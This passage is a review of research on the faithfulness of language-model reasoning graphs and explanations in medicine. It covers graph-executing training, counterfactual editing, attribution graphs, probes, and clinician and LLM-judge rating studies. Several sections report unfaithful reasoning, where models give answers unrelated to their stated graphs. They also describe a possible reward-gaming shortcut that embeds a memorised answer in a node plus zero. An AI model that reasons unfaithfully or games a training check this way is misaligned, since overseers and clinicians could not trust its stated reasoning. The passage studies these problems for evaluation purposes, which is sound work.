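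The models first learn from example graphs, then through reinforcement learning that rewards valid graphs, correct results and steps that match a reference graph. To test faithfulness, Senatorov and colleagues had each model state an answer after writing its graph, and rewarded it when the two agreed. The table gives the accuracy of the graphs and the stated answers for Qwen3-4B, a small model, before and after training.

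| Problem set | Prompted: executed graph | Prompted: stated answer | Trained: executed graph | Trained: stated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iGSM (generated word problems) | 5.2% | 56.5% | 67.9% | 67.6% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 13.7% | 89.1% | 29.4% | 29.8% |
| GSM8K+ (arithmetic with redefined operations) | 10.8% | 21.2% | 44.3% | 0.2% |

On iGSM, the prompted model gave the right answer more than half the time, but its graphs led to the right answer only about one time in twenty, so most of its correct answers did not come from the graphs. After training, the two rates were almost equal.

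Matching scores don't prove that the model derived its answer from the graph, especially when the training rewarded agreement. Senatorov and colleagues therefore applied the editing test of Somov and colleagues. After training, four models passed the full test (F<sub>strong</sub>) an average of 48.2% of the time on iGSM and 40.2% on MATH. The paper concludes that models genuinely rely on their graphs, which is too strong given that they failed more than half the time on both sets.

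GSM8K+ shows that a model can write a correct graph and then give an answer unrelated to it. It takes school word problems that the models had probably seen in training and gives addition, subtraction, multiplication and division new meanings, which are stated in the prompt. After training, Qwen3-4B's graphs were right 44.3% of the time, but its stated answers were almost never right. However, 42.0% of those stated answers were correct for the original problems. The model had written a graph for the new problem and then answered the old one. In medicine, a model might similarly write a graph that accounts for a patient's unusual features and then recommend the textbook treatment.

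If users see only the result of the executed graph, the answer comes from the graph by construction. But this method can be much less accurate. On MATH, the graph-trained models averaged 0.19 accuracy, against 0.61 for models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Senatorov and colleagues suggest that the ordinary models could exploit memorised problems, which may explain part of the gap. They also say that their method suits only problems that a computational graph can naturally represent, and many competition problems may not fit that description. On iGSM, where the problems suit the format, the graph method was more accurate, at 0.59 against 0.32.

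Executing the graph shows how the answer follows from it, but not why the model wrote that graph. In the dose example, the program correctly multiplies 70 by 5 to get 350, but running it doesn't explain why the model chose 5 mg per kg or ignored the patient's kidney function. A model could even put a remembered answer into one node and add zero to it. Senatorov and colleagues tried to keep such graphs out of the training examples by requiring the last node to be an operation, but adding zero meets that requirement.

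Most clinical judgements also lack a rule that a program could apply. Some exceptions are the scores that add up points to estimate stroke risk in people with an irregular heartbeat. But deciding whether to give a blood thinner to someone who often falls means weighing the risk of a stroke against the risk of a bleed, and doctors have no agreed formula for that. Similarly, the lisinopril chain describes how the drug works, but a program could not calculate "prescribe lisinopril" from it without values for the likely benefit, the side effects and the patient's preferences. A developer could supply those values, but choosing them would require most of the judgement, and running the program would not show whether they were right.

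### Graphs extracted from prose

A graph that a program extracts from a model's finished prose can show only what the model wrote down. Patel told the extraction model, GPT-5.4, to record only relationships that the text made explicit. Patel, a physician, then checked 30 of the 750 graphs and judged 98.4% of their arrows correct. The graphs were therefore accurate records of the text, including any reasons the diagnosing model made up after choosing its diagnosis.

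Extraction also adds some variation. Patel scored the similarity between graphs from 0 to 1. When GPT-5.4 processed the same text twice, the two graphs scored 0.825. When Claude Opus 4.7 extracted graphs from 20 of the texts, they scored 0.593 against GPT-5.4's. The graph a clinician sees therefore depends partly on which model extracted it.

Patel found that, across the 50 cases, graphs from pairs of correct models were about as similar (0.488 on average) as graphs from pairs of incorrect ones (0.484). Patel takes this as evidence that a graph's structure captures something that accuracy does not. But graphs with randomly shuffled labels still scored 0.466, so the measure depends little on the graphs' content. In Patel's own breakdown, about 89% of the similarity score came from structural features, such as the mix of arrow types, and about 0.3% from shared findings and diagnoses. The comparison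 therefore can't show whether the correct models reasoned differently about the medicine.

### Measuring dependence between steps

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) combines an extracted graph with measurements of the model that wrote the chain of thought. A language model first reads the chain of thought and marks which earlier steps each step logically needs. The researchers then use the original model's token probabilities to measure how much the prediction of a step depends on the earlier steps it needs (D<sub>2</sub>) and on the rest of the earlier text (D<sub>1</sub>).

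unfaithfulness = D<sub>1</sub> ÷ (D<sub>1</sub> + D<sub>2</sub>)

Suppose a model writes that lisinopril blocks ACE, that this reduces angiotensin II, and that blood pressure therefore falls. The last step should depend mainly on the reduction in angiotensin II. If D<sub>2</sub> is 4 and D<sub>1</sub> is 1, the last step's unfaithfulness score is 0.2. If the model wrote "blood pressure falls" mostly because it had already mentioned lisinopril, D<sub>1</sub> would be larger and the score would rise.

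To check the measure, the researchers gave models help and told them not to mention it. When they told Qwen3-30B that an expert had endorsed its original answer, unfaithfulness at the answer step rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on MATH. When they gave it an outline of the reasoning instead, the score for the whole chain rose from 26.0% to 32.8% on a set of multi-step factual questions, but only from 17.7% to 18.9% on MATH. The scores rose as expected, but mostly by small amounts.

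Unfaithfulness at the answer step tended to be higher when the model was less certain of its answer, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.80. It was not consistently linked to whether the answer was correct, so a hospital could not use the score to flag errors. Training models to be more faithful by this measure had little effect. On MATH, Qwen3-4B's unfaithfulness was 19.8% after ordinary training and 19.7% after training aimed at faithfulness.

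The method has not been tried on medical questions, and it could miss the kind of omission that Matton and colleagues found, because every probability in the calculation is conditioned on the full question. If a model relies on a patient's mental status from the question but leaves it out of the written steps, the score reflects this only if that reliance also changes how the steps depend on each other. The two methods could be combined for a medical graph, with removing findings from the question to test the nodes and measuring dependence between steps to test the arrows.

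A good result on one test would not guarantee a good result on another. Sun compared measures that edit the text the model reads with measures that erase the knowledge behind a reasoning step from the model's parameters. The two kinds of measure were related but asymmetric, so developers who train a model to do well on one should still check the other.

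## Recovering a graph of the model's own inference

Researchers can also estimate a graph from experiments on the model, rather than from what it writes about its reasoning. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues do this by repeatedly editing the input. The nodes in their graphs are concepts a doctor would recognise, such as fever, and one graph covers a whole task. Anthropic's attribution graphs instead trace a single answer through the network's internal computations.

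### Chains of edited patient descriptions

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues applied their method to Gemini 2 Flash, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B, using 1,448 synthetic patient descriptions. It has four phases:

1. The model sorts each description into migraine, sinusitis or influenza. Its answers replace the correct labels, because the graph has to explain the model's diagnoses, right or wrong.
2. The model reads the descriptions in batches of nine and proposes symptoms that separate the three diagnoses. It then labels each description for each symptom, recording whether the symptom is present and which of the diseases it fits. A symptom stays on the list if it points to some diseases but not others in more than a third of the descriptions.
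3. The model rewrites each description to change one symptom at a time, and each accepted rewrite is the starting point for the next.
4. An algorithm called σ-CG searches the rewritten texts for statistical dependence among the symptom labels and the diagnosis, and draws the arrows.

The third phase is necessary because the original descriptions cover too few combinations of symptoms. Each symptom can take one of eight labels, so four symptoms have 8<sup>4</sup>, or 4,096, possible combinations.

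In the paper's example, a patient writes, "I feel a strong headache that gets worse in the light." The model has labelled light sensitivity as a sign of migraine, and the method prompts it to weaken that link without changing anything else. It might write, "I feel a strong headache since this morning." The model then labels the new text. The method accepts the rewrite if light sensitivity no longer points to migraine and the labels of no more than one or two other symptoms have changed. Otherwise the model gets up to five more attempts. Each description goes through 11 rounds, so a description with four symptoms yields up to 44 new texts.

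This rewrite removes the mention of light sensitivity but adds a time of onset. Onset isn't on any of the final symptom lists, so the check would miss the addition. If the diagnosis changed because the headache was now recent, light sensitivity would wrongly appear responsible.

The method requires that the text affect the diagnosis only through the listed symptoms, so the graph would be made entirely of symptoms even if the model relied on a patient's age or choice of words. The prompt also tells the model to answer "influenza" when no condition stands out, so some arrows may reflect that instruction instead of the model's medical judgement.

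### How well the graph predicts the diagnosis

Nobody has a true graph of a model's inference to compare these graphs with, so Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues measured predictive fidelity instead. They trained a simple statistical model to predict the language model's diagnosis from the labels of the symptoms with arrows into the diagnosis, which are called its parents. They then did the same with every set of symptoms that lacked at least one parent.

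| Model | Accuracy using the parents | Average accuracy using other sets | How often the parents ranked in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 0.67 | 0.61 | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.67 | 0.59 | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.63 | 0.56 | 50% |

Guessing would score 0.33, so the parents are informative, but predictions based on them were still wrong about a third of the time. Their lead over the other sets is also less impressive than it looks, because many of those sets are smaller and so contain less information. If all four of Gemini's symptoms were parents, every other set would be missing at least one of them, and the parents would almost certainly score highest.

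The researchers reason that, once the parents are known, the other symptoms should add nothing. A direct test would add other symptoms to the parents and check that accuracy stays the same, but the main comparison excludes these larger sets. According to the appendix, rival sets sometimes tied with the parents but never beat them, which is hard to reconcile with the parents identified for Qwen ranking outside the top three half the time.

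A deeper problem is that the same model names the symptoms, labels the texts, writes the edits and judges whether they worked. One possible label for light sensitivity is "fits migraine only", which already contains much of the diagnosis. The labels also come from a separate prompt, so when they predict the diagnosis, two of the model's outputs agree, but the diagnosis may not have depended on the labelled symptoms. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors in self-labelling could spread, and suggest human audits or checks by other models.

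The algorithm pools all the edited descriptions and does not compare the diagnosis before and after each edit. Matton and colleagues make that kind of comparison. It would give more direct evidence, and the edited descriptions would allow it here too.

To measure stability, the researchers rebuilt the graph as the edited texts accumulated. At each stage they made ten graphs from random 80% samples and kept the arrows that appeared in at least five. They counted the arrows that differed between stages. The count fell to zero for Gemini and Qwen but levelled off slightly above zero for GPT-OSS. A stable graph shows that more texts of the same kind would not change the result, but the graph could still be wrong, since a consistent labelling error would produce the same wrong arrow every time. The researchers also searched for concepts only once per model, and they say different batches might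 have produced different concepts.

All three models listed fever, facial pressure, nasal congestion and light sensitivity, and two added fatigue. These symptoms match the variables that the dataset's creators used to generate the descriptions, and Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues present the match as a success. But the prompt that asks for symptoms includes a worked example with three invented patients, and all five symptoms appear in it next to the disease they suggest. The models may have found the symptoms in the data, copied them from the example, or done both.

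Synthetic descriptions also make the task easier than real notes would, because real notes include old diagnoses, medication and irrelevant complaints. On real film reviews, the three models produced quite different lists of concepts. The paper attributes this to different reasoning, but with only a single run, chance or different names for similar ideas could also explain it. A better test would be to train a model to follow a known rule, such as diagnosing migraine whenever a patient mentions light, and see whether the method recovers that rule.

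### Tracing one answer through the network

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic builds an attribution graph. A single neuron in a language model often has many unrelated functions, so a graph of neurons would be almost impossible to read. The researchers therefore train a replacement model that imitates the original using features, each of which often corresponds to a recognisable concept. The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, but only a small fraction are active on any one prompt.

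The influence of one feature, s, on another, t, is

A(s → t) = a<sub>s</sub> × w(s → t)

where a<sub>s</sub> is how active the first feature is and w is the strength of the connection. With invented numbers, a pregnancy feature with activity 4 and a connection of 0.5 adds 2.0 to a preeclampsia feature, while a headache feature with activity 2 and a connection of 0.1 adds only 0.2. Software computes these influences, removes the weak ones, and leaves a graph that often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. The researchers then group related features by hand, and test the resulting story by suppressing a group in the original model.

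In the preeclampsia case, pregnancy had by far the strongest influence on the diagnosis, followed by blood pressure. The headache, abdominal pain and liver enzymes contributed less. A doctor could use this ranking to judge whether the model weighed the findings sensibly, which is harder to do from the answer alone.

Another medical example in Lindsey and colleagues was much less clear. A 45-year-old man had fatigue, worsening breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. Its written rationale was simply that chest pain could indicate a heart attack or angina and would make the case more urgent. In the graph, the swelling and breathlessness led to heart failure, as expected. But features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, also contributed to the answer, even though they received only weak input from the man's symptoms.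 The researchers could not tell whether the model was weighing the two conditions against each other. They found that models seem to apply many rules of thumb at once, some more clinically sound than others.

Lindsey and colleagues describe their medical cases as simple ones with textbook symptoms, and warn that the tools are not advanced enough for anyone to trust a model's medical answers without experts. One reason is that the replacement model may work differently from the original. For a small test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. For each prompt they study, the researchers add correction terms, called "error nodes", that make the outputs match exactly, but these terms have no interpretation.

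Suppressing features in the original model can show that the answer needed them, but not that the graph includes everything important. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) applies a stricter standard to graphs of this kind by disabling everything outside the graph and checking whether the model still behaves the same way.

Attribution graphs also leave out a central part of the computation, which is how attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, determines which earlier words the model draws on. The method takes those choices as given. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because of a feature for the token after "(b)", but not how it knew that 1945 was right. Medical exam questions use the same format, so their graphs could have the same gap. For a system with a supplied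 graph, the method might show that "lisinopril" came from a triple in the prompt, but not why the model picked that triple over the others.

The graphs normally show only active features, so a clinician who wants to know why a model never considered a blood clot in the lung may find nothing about it in the graph. The term "attribution graph" also has more than one meaning. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, use it for a graph linking the words of the prompt and the response.

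### Predicting errors from the shape of the graph

An attribution graph might be useful even if no clinician reads it. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could detect wrong answers from the graph's shape. They had Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, answer general-knowledge questions using retrieved passages. For each of three question sets, they built graphs with tokens as nodes for 500 right and 500 wrong answers.

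Graphs for correct answers had longer paths and more connections, and depended less on a single central node. The researchers trained a classifier on half of the graphs and tested it on the rest. On average, it was 11.53% more accurate than asking the model whether its own answer was correct. But a harder question or a longer answer might also change the graph's shape, and comparing the classifier with the model's self-judgement doesn't rule this out.

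The classifier detects errors rather than unfaithfulness, because another language model had labelled the answers as right or wrong. The paper nevertheless describes this as detecting "unfaithful" answers.

Guo and colleagues also noticed that, in wrong answers, the early layers linked the question to matching text in the passages before they had processed the question itself. In those layers, they therefore strengthened attention within the question and weakened attention to the passages. In later layers, they strengthened the question's influence on the answer. On 667 questions with both helpful and distracting passages, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%. This improvement supports their explanation of the errors, although they made all the changes together and compared the result only with the unmodified model. They did not test medical questions.

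### Decodable and used information

Information is decodable if researchers can recover it from a model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes at each layer. The model uses the information if changing it there changes what the model does. In Pearl's terms, decoding establishes an association, while showing that the model uses the information requires an intervention. For example, if a patient's notes mention a cat, researchers could probably decode this from the hidden states while the model recommends lisinopril, but erasing it from those states would be unlikely to change the recommendation.

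Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) examined both questions in *LLMs Think with DAGs*. They used logic puzzles in which facts and rules lead to a conclusion through known steps, so each proof forms a directed acyclic graph. They trained probes, small programs that read information from hidden states, to estimate how deep each statement lies in the proof, how many steps separate two statements, and whether an arrow joins them. If the lisinopril chain were a proof, blood pressure would be three steps from the start and two steps from ACE activity, with an arrow joining it to cardiovascular events.

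The probes worked best on the middle layers, peaking around layer 25 in Qwen3-14B. They did much worse without the facts and rules, and almost completely failed when the researchers shuffled the correct values. So the hidden states contained information about the structure of the proofs beyond what could be inferred from the wording of each statement.

To test whether the model used this information, Zhong and colleagues nudged the hidden states of Qwen3-4B towards the correct graph as it wrote. They ran 121 puzzles that the model had previously got wrong three times each. Without a nudge, 47 of the 363 attempts were correct. One nudge raised this to 63, and three raised it to 73. On puzzles the model had previously got right, the number of correct attempts barely changed from 332.

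These results are some evidence that the model uses the graph, but not enough to justify the paper's title. Four-fifths of the attempts on the difficult puzzles failed even with three nudges. The researchers calculated each nudge from the correct proof, so it may have carried clues to the answer as well as the proof's structure. They also chose nudge strengths that helped with failures, and compared the results only with no nudge. Nudging the model equally hard towards a scrambled graph would have been a better control.

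The probes would also be poor at exposing bad reasoning. They are trained on correct proofs, so they measure how much of the right structure is present. If a model reached a diagnosis by a consistent but wrong route, the probes might show that the right structure was missing, but they would not show the route the model took. Zhong and colleagues note that the correct graph is not available for arbitrary user questions, and doctors would rarely have one for a patient.

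The fidelity scores of Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues show only that symptom labels predict the diagnosis, whereas suppressing the preeclampsia features tests whether the model used those features. But an intervention can push a network into a state it would never reach on its own. When Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude decides whether it can answer a question, they had to change features by far more than their normal activity to get interesting effects. They took this as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

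### What a clinician could get from each method

| Method | What it describes | Access needed | Effort for the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual chains | Concepts associated with a model's answers across a whole task | Many prompts to the model | Low, with four or five familiar symptoms |
| Attribution graph | Part of the mechanism behind one answer | The network's internal activity and a trained replacement model | High, even for specialists |
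| Classifier based on graph shape | Whether one answer is likely to be wrong | The same as an attribution graph, plus answers marked right or wrong | Very low, with a single score |
| Graph probes | How much of a known proof the hidden states contain | Hidden states and correct graphs for training | Low, but seldom available for a real patient |

A whole-task graph would be most useful to a hospital choosing between models. If one model's graph had no arrow from facial pressure to the diagnosis, the hospital could test that model on more patients with sinusitis. The graph is much less informative about an individual patient, who may be an exception to the general pattern. The method also works only for tasks with a fixed list of answers, so it could not yet explain an open-ended treatment plan. The cost is manageable, at about $540 for the three Gemini tasks and under $5 in computing for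 the open models.

An attribution graph concerns the individual patient, but it explains the choice of only one token, and a treatment plan contains hundreds of tokens. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained reader usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours, before any follow-up experiments. This is too slow for a consultation, though it could be worthwhile when a hospital investigates a serious error. The clinician would probably see a simplified diagram and so depend on how a researcher had named and grouped the features.

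Access to the model may matter more than reading time, because a hospital that uses a closed model through an ordinary subscription could run the counterfactual-chain method itself, but only the developer could produce an attribution graph.

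## Asking clinicians to rate explanations

Most researchers assess an explanation by asking a few clinicians to score it, often from 1 to 5, rather than by experimenting on the model. This requires no access to the model, and clinicians notice medical mistakes that a program would miss. But the scores depend heavily on who gives them. In several studies, clinicians who read the same explanations agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance.

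### How to run a rating study

1. Choose what to rate. Medical correctness, missing information, clarity and likely usefulness need separate questions, because an explanation can be clear and wrong.
2. Describe the points on each scale. In *InsightFlow*, a completeness score of 1 meant that a graph left out most of the patient's problems, and a 5 meant that it covered the problems, their triggers and the underlying vulnerabilities.
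3. Train the raters on practice cases until they apply the scales in the same way.
4. Hide which system produced each explanation, and shuffle the order.
5. Have several clinicians rate every explanation independently.
6. Report how often they agreed on individual explanations, as well as the average scores.

Hiding an explanation's source doesn't fully blind raters, because they can still see whether it is a graph or a paragraph. Asking about each quality separately also doesn't guarantee that raters will judge each one independently. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), people scored explanations in 30 scenarios, and their ratings for trust, completeness, consistency and other qualities mostly rose and fell together. A clinician who likes how a graph looks may therefore rate its arrows more highly.

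### What the main questionnaires measure

Gao and colleagues adapted the Safer Dx Instrument, a survey about the safety of diagnoses, to evaluate DR.KNOWS, which retrieves paths from a medical knowledge graph. GPT-3.5 wrote its reasoning for 92 hospital notes, once with the retrieved paths and once without. Two medical professionals scored whether the reasoning showed an understanding of the note, was correct, and recalled true and relevant facts. They also answered yes-or-no questions, including whether it left out a diagnosis or the evidence for one. Two senior physicians refined the rating guidelines on five sample cases, and the raters could start only when their agreement with the physicians and each other reached a kappa of 0.7 (explained below).

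The raters strongly endorsed the model's rationale for 51 notes when it had the paths and 46 when it didn't. Gao and colleagues report P < .001 for this comparison, which is surprisingly small for a difference of five notes and may come from the full five-point scores. There were also more omissions with the paths, 15 compared with 9 without them (P = .16). The study was too small to show whether the paths caused the extra omissions, but asking raters about omissions pointed to a possible harm that the improved F-scores did not reveal.

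Satisfaction scales are more subjective. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines satisfaction as how well users feel they understand a system. Users rate statements about an explanation, such as that it has enough detail, helps with their goals, and lets them judge when to trust the system. Answers to the different items were consistent with each other (Cronbach's alpha was 0.86), but this shows only that the items measure something in common.

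In a test of whether the scale could detect bad explanations, eight volunteers rated good and bad explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. The bad ones were sparse and included irrelevant details and false statements. Good explanations averaged 42.75 points and bad ones 30.00, a difference that was large but not statistically significant at the 5% level. Hoffman and colleagues dropped the item about irrelevant details because many people found it confusing. Its absence is a serious gap when rating retrieved graphs, which often contain many paths unrelated to the answer.

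*Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (Holzinger, Carrington and Müller, 2019) proposed the System Causability Scale, particularly for use in medicine. "Causability" is their word for how well an explanation gives its user causal understanding in a particular setting. The user rates ten statements from 1 to 5, including whether the explanations were consistent, arrived in good time and required no outside help. The score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50.

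In one example, a doctor gave the Framingham Risk Tool, which predicts heart disease from age, cholesterol, blood pressure and other factors, a score of 43 out of 50, or 0.86. The doctor gave only 3 out of 5 for whether the data included all relevant causal factors, which lowered the overall score by just 0.04. A causal graph that left out an important cause could also lose only 0.04.

The doctor also gave the tool 5 out of 5 for helping to understand causality, although its inputs predict the outcome but may not cause it. HDL cholesterol, for example, predicts heart disease well, but drugs that raise it have mostly failed to prevent heart attacks. A high rating can show that a clinician feels she understands the causes, but she could still be wrong about them.

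Little evidence supports this scale. *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024) notes that the scale's validation rests on one small medical pilot study. In *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025) produced an Italian version and checked its wording through expert ratings and interviews. These checks do not show that people with higher scores understand more.

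Its scores are also easy to misread. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) treats 0.68 as an average result. That figure seems to come from the System Usability Scale, an older questionnaire on which 68 out of 100 is about average. But the usability scale starts at 0, while the lowest possible causability score is 0.20. Equally favourable answers would score 68 on the usability scale and about 0.74 for causability.

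### How to measure agreement

Suppose two clinicians each accept or reject 100 explanations:

| | Rater B accepts | Rater B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A accepts | 80 | 7 |
| Rater A rejects | 8 | 5 |

They agree on 85 of the 100. But both accept nearly everything, so they would often agree even if neither read the explanations. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

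Rater A accepts 87% of the explanations and rater B accepts 88%. By chance, they would both accept 0.87 × 0.88 = 76.6% and both reject 0.13 × 0.12 = 1.6%, for a chance agreement of 78.1%. Their observed agreement is 85.0%, so kappa is (0.850 − 0.781) ÷ (1 − 0.781), or about 0.31, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

The low figure reflects a real problem. Both raters rejected only five of the 20 explanations that at least one of them rejected. If the study is meant to find bad explanations, these raters can't do that reliably.

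Kappa can also make agreement look worse than it is when nearly all the explanations are good. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, is 0.81 for the same table. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) reports raw agreement, kappa and AC1. Reporting all three prevents researchers from picking the most flattering one, but publishing the table itself is even better.

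Ordinary kappa is also too strict for five-point scales, because it treats a 3 and a 4 as being as far apart as a 1 and a 5. Quadratic-weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a one-point difference counts a sixteenth as much as a four-point one.

### Three studies of clinicians' ratings

In *InsightFlow*, Llama 3 8B generated causal graphs from 46 therapy sessions. Psychology trainees and practitioners scored the graphs for completeness, consistency with the psychological literature, specificity, plausibility of nodes, plausibility of arrows, and utility. Plausibility meant support in the transcript, and utility meant that a clinician could use the graph to plan treatment without much correction. The average on each dimension was between 3.2 and 3.4 out of 5, where 3 meant acceptable with some refinement. The methods section mentions five raters, but the results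 cover three.

The three raters' average totals were fairly close, at 22.3, 19.3 and 19.7 out of 30, but Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance among more than two raters, ranged only from −0.02 to 0.07. The raters were roughly similarly strict overall but disagreed about which graphs should be rated highly, so their scores are a poor guide to the quality of any particular graph. The paper also concludes that the model's graphs are comparable to experts' work, but the ratings can't support that comparison because the raters scored only the model's graphs.

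Clinicians may also overlook a causal mistake when asked whether an arrow is plausible. The model often added a direct arrow from A to C where a clinician would draw A → B → C, and the experts generally found these extra links plausible. They may well be plausible in the sense that A leads to C, but researchers should ask specifically whether A also affects C by a route other than B.

In *Evaluation of Causal Reasoning for Large Language Models in Contextualized Clinical Scenarios* (Bhasuran, Prosperi and colleagues, 2025), four medically trained experts rated answers from two older models, GPT-o1 and Llama 3.2, to 99 questions about blood tests. There were 33 questions for each of Pearl's three layers. The experts marked each answer right or wrong and scored its reasoning from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

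A majority of the four experts accepted 60 of 66 answers about interventions, 54 of 66 about counterfactuals and 45 of 66 about associations. On the accepted answers, the average share of experts in the majority was 0.95, 0.91 and 0.87, respectively. But a majority of four raters is always at least 0.75, and these averages exclude ties, of which there were 13 for associations alone.

The paper also reports AUROCs of 0.80 for GPT-o1 and 0.73 for Llama as measures of how well the models reasoned. Bhasuran and colleagues calculated these by comparing each expert's ratings with the panel's majority vote, which included that expert's own vote. The figures therefore describe how closely the experts agreed with each other, not how often the models were right.

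Scores for reasoning could vary widely between experts. One question compared the HbA1c (a measure of long-term blood sugar) of a 54-year-old smoker and a 24-year-old non-smoker, and the four experts gave Llama's explanation 5, 3, 1 and 5. Unanimous approval was not reliable either. All four experts endorsed Llama's claim that quitting smoking would lower a man's LDL cholesterol, and all four endorsed GPT-o1's answer to a question about quitting, which stated that smoking has no direct, immediate effect on LDL. Each claim sounds reasonable by itself, but the two are hard to reconcile. Showing raters both answers together would have made the conflict easier to spot.

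In *TT-XAI* (Miok, Škrlj and colleagues, 2025), the raters differed even in their average scores. The system explains predictions of long hospital stays for patients with kidney stones. One method of generating explanations gave the language model the full discharge note, and the other added a list of keywords. Three specialists scored the clarity and clinical usefulness of explanations for ten patients, without knowing which method had produced each one.

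| Method | Specialist 1 | Specialist 2 | Specialist 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full note | 2.73 | 1.55 | 3.45 | 2.58 |
| Full note and keywords | 3.11 | 3.00 | 3.33 | 3.15 |

One specialist rated the full-note explanations poor, and another rated the same explanations better than average. Miok and colleagues call the preference for keywords a consensus, but specialist 3 slightly preferred the full note, and without specialist 2 the advantage of keywords shrinks from 0.57 to 0.13. The study includes no measure of how well the specialists agreed on individual explanations.

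If the specialists gave whole-number scores, the averages in the top row fit eleven explanations and those in the bottom row fit nine, although there should have been ten of each. One explanation may have been counted under the wrong method. The specialists also read bullet points that another language model had written from the explanation and the keywords, rather than the original explanations, so the summaries may have hidden some of the differences between the methods.

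### What clinicians notice

Despite these problems, clinicians can find errors that automatic scores miss. An automatic arrow score can be no better than its reference, and the reference in the pregnancy study by Komarasamy and colleagues lacked many arrows that a clinician considered established.

Omissions are especially hard for a program to find, because finding them requires knowing what the answer should have included. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) describes a chatbot's answer about exercise in pregnancy that both a clinician and a language model judged incomplete. Only the clinician noticed that it failed to warn against weights that could drop on the abdomen. If a developer had used the language model's criticisms to improve the answer, it would still have lacked this safety warning.

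Researchers can learn more from these readings by asking clinicians to list errors as well as give scores. Moramarco, Savkov and colleagues (2021) argue in *Towards objectively evaluating the quality of generated medical summaries* that counting errors is more objective and easier to reproduce than rating on a scale. For the lisinopril graph, a clinician could mark each arrow as right, wrong or unsure and write down any missing factor, such as pregnancy or high potassium. A developer could act on that list but could do little with a completeness score of 3. The errors still need to be judged for severity, since a missing warning about pregnancy matters far more than a vague label.

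### Language models as judges

Clinicians' time is expensive, so many researchers have a language model do the scoring. To calibrate an LLM judge, they give it and several clinicians the same explanations and rubric, then compare the scores item by item. In *MedCaseAgent* (2026), five clinicians each reviewed six of ten hospital cases, which gave 30 pairs of clinician and judge assessments. The clinician and the judge agreed in 23 to 26 of the 30 pairs, depending on the dimension. For clinical coherence, the weighted kappa was 0.76. These are good results, but they come from only ten cases, and the paper gives no confidence intervals that account for the same cases and clinicians appearing in several pairs.

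The definition of agreement can make a judge look better or worse. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) reports that judge and clinician scores were within one point 79% to 93% of the time, with the lowest agreement on clinical safety. But on a five-point scale, two people choosing scores at random would be that close 52% of the time. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found that median agreement with experts was 0.83 across 13 studies. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time.

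LLM judges can also be biased towards leniency or strictness. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, four LLM judges and two clinicians assessed whether 50 answers expressed suitable uncertainty. GPT-5.5 was more lenient than the human reference on 16 answers and stricter on one, and the other three judges also tended to be more lenient. The judge in *PatientAgentBench* was stricter than clinicians on most dimensions. A judge calibrated on one task therefore needs to be checked again on another.

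LLM judges do best on narrow questions. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), they extracted diagnoses from text and recorded whether a model had changed its answer, with precision and recall of at least 0.95 measured against a clinician's check. A judge could similarly record whether a graph mentions a patient's potassium level, but deciding whether leaving it out matters is much harder.

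A judge may reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, when the judge and the clinician both considered an answer complete, their reasoning matched in 49.4% of cases and had nothing in common in 49.3%.

### When averages agree and individual ratings don't

Many papers compare only the average scores given by human raters and an LLM judge. Petridis, Margaritis and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic AI in Medicine; improved performance and explainability*, had two people and an LLM judge score 50 explanations of a diagnosis of fluid around the lungs. For the accuracy of citations, the people averaged 4.26 and 4.00, and the judge averaged 4.18. Petridis and colleagues interpreted such results as strong alignment and used the judge to score 1,000 explanations. But a clinician who scores two explanations 5 and 1 has the same average as a judge who scores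 them 1 and 5, even though they disagree on both explanations.

In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of explaining a model's predictions of death in intensive care. Their new method groups the model's internal signals into clinical concepts, such as worsening kidney injury, while an older method lists the individual readings that mattered most. A language model turned each analysis into prose. Four specialists with at least ten years' experience and an LLM judge, GPT-4o, then compared the two explanations for each of 50 patient stays. The researchers checked both the averages and the individual ratings.

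The preferences below are in the order new method, older method, tie. The last two columns give average agreement on individual pairs.

| Question | Clinicians' majority | LLM judge | Kappa among clinicians | Kappa between clinicians and judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which identifies clinical concepts better? | 39 / 4 / 7 | 33 / 15 / 2 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| Which is more useful for deciding what to do? | 23 / 9 / 18 | 32 / 18 / 0 | 0.18 | −0.01 |
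| Which better represents its source analysis? | 4 / 4 / 42 | 15 / 11 / 24 | −0.06 | 0.08 |

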